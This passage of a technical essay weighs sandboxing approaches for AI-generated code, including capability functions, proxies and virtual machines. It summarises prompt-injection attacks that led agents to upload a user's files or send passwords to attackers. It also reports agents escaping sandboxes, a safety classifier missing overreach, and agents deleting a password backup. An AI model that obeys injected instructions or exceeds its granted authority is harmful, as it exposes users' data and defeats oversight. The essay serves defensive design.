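Gemma's gain from scripts is small enough to be due to chance, but the other two models' gains are not. When the declarations said only that a function returned a list or a dictionary, Gemma and Nemotron did worse with scripts than with ordinary tool calls (fourth column). A model that calls one tool at a time sees each result before its next step, but a model that writes a script has to know the form of every result in advance. The museum's program for finding unpaid bookings assumes that `getPayment` returns nothing when a school has not paid. If the function returned `{ paid: false }` instead,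 the program would report that every school had paid.

*The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (2026) compared code with tool calls across 14 models, and according to Rai, code did at least as well for 11 of them. Neither study measured the downsides of restricting the code. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) came closer by having agents write in a safe subset of Scala 3, whose compiler records which capabilities each value can use. Before a program runs, the compiler rejects it if it would use a capability it has not declared.

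On simulated customer service for an airline and a shop, all three models tested scored between 0.8 and 3.7 percentage points higher with this system than with ordinary tool calls. At most 7.93 percent of the generated snippets in those tests needed another attempt after a compiler error. On repairs to real software, the one model tested solved 41.7 percent of 300 problems with the system instead of 43.3 percent, a difference of five problems. Because the comparison was with tool calls, some of the gain may come from writing code at all, and this could hide a drop in scores caused by the discipline itself.

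The result is encouraging for Hardened JavaScript, because models' training data contains very little Scala of this kind and a great deal of JavaScript. But Scala's compiler finds a forbidden operation before the program runs. Under SES, a program that calls a missing function fails only when it reaches the call, perhaps after sending half of the museum's reminders.

Restrictions do much more harm when the model does not know about them. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) ran 12 models on 89 command-line tasks, first without restrictions and then under a strict policy. The policy limited the network to approved addresses, made most of the file system read-only and removed administrator rights. Nobody told the agents about these limits, so they encountered each one only as an error. Their success rates fell by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and their costs rose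 by 16 to 167 percent. Most of the extra failures were runs that timed out or ended with a wrong solution. Seven of the tasks were impossible under the policy.

For at least one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, most of the loss came from the mildest restriction, which was working as an ordinary user instead of an administrator. It solved 71.9 percent of the tasks as an administrator, 56.6 percent as an ordinary user and 53.9 percent under the full policy. Many of the tasks involve existing software, such as setting up a web server, so the old compatibility problem also applies here.

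Generated JavaScript has that problem whenever it imports a library. According to Endo's *ses shim*, even the libraries that run unchanged under SES usually get their powers from globals such as `fetch` or modules such as `net`. A team can review a LavaMoat policy each time it updates a permanent application, but not each time a model writes a program that will run a few seconds later. The host can instead offer a fixed set of libraries it has already reviewed. For small jobs, such as formatting a date, the model can write the code itself, although a popular library has had more testing.

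### Who writes the refund function?

Suppose the museum's agent has to refund a school whose visit the museum cancelled. The museum could give the generated program `fetch` and the museum's password for the payment company. It could instead put the program behind a proxy that allows requests only to the payment company and adds the password. The program could still refund any other school, or do anything else the company allows with that password.

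*Who Grades the Agent?* (2026), which describes a safer way to test coding agents, reports this gap in its own system: the proxy approves destinations, while a task needs particular operations at those destinations. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an attack that used such a gap. Claude Cowork, the company's agent for office work, ran in a virtual machine that could contact Anthropic's servers because the product needed them. A malicious file in a user's folder contained hidden instructions and an attacker's access key. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's other files to the attacker's Anthropic account. The proxy allowed the upload because the address was approved. Anthropic concluded that approving an address is a capability grant covering every function available there.

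A function for the museum's refund can be much narrower:

```js
const makeRefund = booking => {
  let used = false;
  return harden(async () => {
    if (used) throw new Error('refund already requested');
    used = true;
    await payments.refund(booking.paymentId, booking.price);
  });
};
```

The museum gives the program the function that `makeRefund(cancelledBooking)` returns, but not the booking record. The program controls only whether and when it calls that function. Setting `used` before the `await` prevents two quick calls from producing two refunds.

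A model could write these lines in seconds, but they contain several of the museum's business decisions. The school gets the full price back, and a person has to decide whether to try again if the payment company's server fails. Another museum might keep a deposit, so a model can only follow such rules if someone has stated them.

The reusable library by Odersky and colleagues has about 1,000 lines. Their interfaces for the airline and the shop took a few hundred lines each, about as many as the tool descriptions they replaced. Agents can help write such interfaces from existing descriptions, with people reviewing the result. But the airline and shop interfaces copy the old tools one for one, so they are just as broad. The airline's `cancelReservation`, for example, takes a reservation number as text, much like the function in Kapoor's example that fetched any customer's orders.

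Models have done poorly in tests of writing access rules. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026), in *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies*, had a model translate 372 rules from English into Rego, a language for access policies. With a single prompt, only 15.3 percent of the results compiled, met style rules and passed tests of both permitted and forbidden requests. A process that broke each rule into parts and checked them raised this to 50.3 percent. Some failures were only stylistic, but others were dangerous. When a rule limited access to the owner of a record, the model dropped that condition 60 percent of the time with the single prompt. A typical mistake was to give any nurse the access that the rule gave only to "the assigned nurse". With the longer process, the model kept the ownership condition every time.

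Such mistakes are easy to miss because the faulty rule is still valid code. *Reparo* (2026) reports that models produced valid access policies in 99 to 100 percent of cases after automatic repair, but "valid" there means that the language's checker accepted the policy. A checker would also accept `makeRefund` without the `used` variable.

*FORTIS* (2026) found that leading models also have trouble choosing among existing tools, and tend to pick broader ones than a task requires. One cause was requests about several items, for which models chose a tool that covered everything instead of using a narrow tool repeatedly. This may matter less when models write programs, since a program can call a narrow tool for each of 40 bookings in a one-line loop.

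Training can make a model less likely to use more authority than a task needs, but the improvement may not carry over to new situations. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) trained a small model to use only the authority each task needed. On the project's own test tasks, the share of runs that succeeded but used excess authority fell from 4.56 to 0.79 percent. On an outside test, where an ordinary tool fails and a more powerful one is available, the share of cases in which the model overreached barely changed, from 45.2 to 45.0 percent.

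Some tasks have no single narrowest grant. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examined the permissions that Google and Microsoft publish for their online services. For about 30 percent of the Microsoft tasks and 3.2 percent of the Google ones, several minimal sets of permissions were sufficient, and each allowed different operations. Someone then has to choose which unneeded operations are less harmful to allow. A host that writes its own function can often avoid this choice because it is not limited to the published permissions.

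Narrow functions also do not control where data goes once a program has it, as with the unpaid bookings on the lobby screen. Odersky and colleagues address this by putting secret data in a container. The compiler lets a program transform the contents only with functions that hold no capabilities, which therefore cannot send the data anywhere. The researchers ran 131 attacks and tasks with each of two models, and no secret appeared in the agent's output when the container was used. Without it, secrets leaked in 1.5 percent of trials with one model and 8.4 percent with the other. Hardened JavaScript has no equivalent compiler check.

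### People get tired of saying yes

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked its user for permission before running a command or changing a file. Users approved about 93 percent of these requests. Most of the requests may have been reasonable, but Anthropic says that users paid less attention as requests accumulated. Anthropic then added an operating-system sandbox that lets the agent write inside the project's folder and blocks the network by default. The agent rarely has to ask for permission inside the sandbox, and the number of requests fell by 84 percent.

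Generated programs make individual approvals even less practical. A MetaMask user approves a Snap's permissions once, at installation, but an agent may write a new program for every request. *DADL* (2026), which presents a language for describing a company's tools to agents, also points out that when an agent writes code, the software around it handles only a tool for searching and a tool for running programs. A user can no longer allow the tool that lists bookings and refuse the one that makes refunds. The user would have to approve whole programs, probably without reading them, so the host has to put the limits in the functions it supplies.

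Capability systems can avoid many of these questions by treating the user's choice of an object as permission to use it. Awad solved the puzzle of the bagel shop and the map this way. Similarly, in Claude Cowork, the user selects a folder, and the virtual machine gets access to that folder and almost nothing else on the computer. When a museum employee selects a booking and clicks "refund", the host can create the refund function for that booking without asking again.

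Another solution is to have a model approve actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that screens the riskier ones. It blocked only 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions, but it missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but misclassified it as something the user had agreed to. The sample is small, but such a classifier cannot replace a limit on what the program can reach.

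Approval also fails when the user has been fooled. In an internal exercise, an Anthropic researcher emailed a colleague a harmless-looking prompt to run in Claude Code. Its setup steps included an instruction to send the colleague's cloud passwords to an outside address. Anthropic repeated the prompt 25 times, and Claude sent the passwords 24 times. A program with no reference to the password file could not have sent them, whatever the user approved.

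### Faster attackers and a shared process

AI models can help attackers search a sandbox for flaws, and they can also find ways around its limits on their own. Anthropic writes that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding unexpected routes to a goal, often through gaps nobody thought to close.

This probably matters more for a sandbox that shares a process with its host. In SES, a single leaked reference to a powerful object can give a guest everything the host has, as the `import` flaw of 2023 did. An AI that writes guest code may also be good at finding such leaks. Few people who wrote gadgets for Caja had any reason to break out of it, but Anthropic has seen Claude models escape from a sandbox just to finish a task. Defenders can also use AI models to look for leaks, and SES is small enough for the models to examine thoroughly. Its few maintainers would still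 have to fix any flaws the models found before an attacker exploited them.

A virtual machine gives the guest its own operating system, so an escape requires a flaw in the hypervisor, the program that keeps virtual machines apart. Anthropic reports that the hypervisors and other standard barriers in its products were dependable, but the proxy it had built itself failed, so it advises companies to be wary of custom components. That advice counts against SES, which far fewer attackers have tested than the common hypervisors. It also applies to every function like `makeRefund`. However, a mistake in SES can expose the whole host, not just some refunds as a mistake in `makeRefund` does.

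Each kind of barrier protects against problems that the other does not. A virtual machine around the museum's program would still confine it if it escaped SES, and could limit its use of time and memory, which compartments cannot. But the attack on Cowork succeeded even though the virtual machine worked as designed, because the machine had no way to separate a legitimate request to Anthropic's servers from a theft. A JavaScript program in a compartment with no general network function could not have made that upload.

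Compartments confine only JavaScript, so they would not have suited Cowork itself, which runs ordinary commands. Odersky and colleagues have the same problem with commands that their Scala programs start, and recommend an additional sandbox where security is critical.

Virtual machines have drawbacks of their own. At first the whole Cowork agent ran inside one, so if the virtual machine failed to start, the user could not ask the agent what was wrong. Anthropic moved the agent outside and left only the code it executes in the virtual machine. Companies also found that their security software could not monitor activity inside the virtual machine.

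A barrier can also be weaker than its operators think. Claude Code used to read a project's settings before it asked the user whether to trust the folder, so a command an attacker had put in those settings ran without the user's consent. After outsiders reported the flaw, Anthropic made the program wait for the user's answer.

### When the task needs the dangerous power

No sandbox can prevent a program from misusing authority that its task requires. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) asked four coding agents to tidy a folder of five files, two of which were junk. Three of the four also deleted a backup of the user's passwords and access keys. An agent needs permission to delete files to tidy a folder. The host could supply a function that deletes only the junk, but it would first have to decide which files are junk, which is the job it gave the agent. The host can limit the damage from mistakes,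 for example by moving files to a holding folder instead of deleting them. Cowork has a setting that lets the agent change files in a folder but not delete them. Refunds are harder to undo. If the museum gives a program the right to refund one booking, the program can still issue the refund after the school has visited, and the museum may not be able to get the money back.
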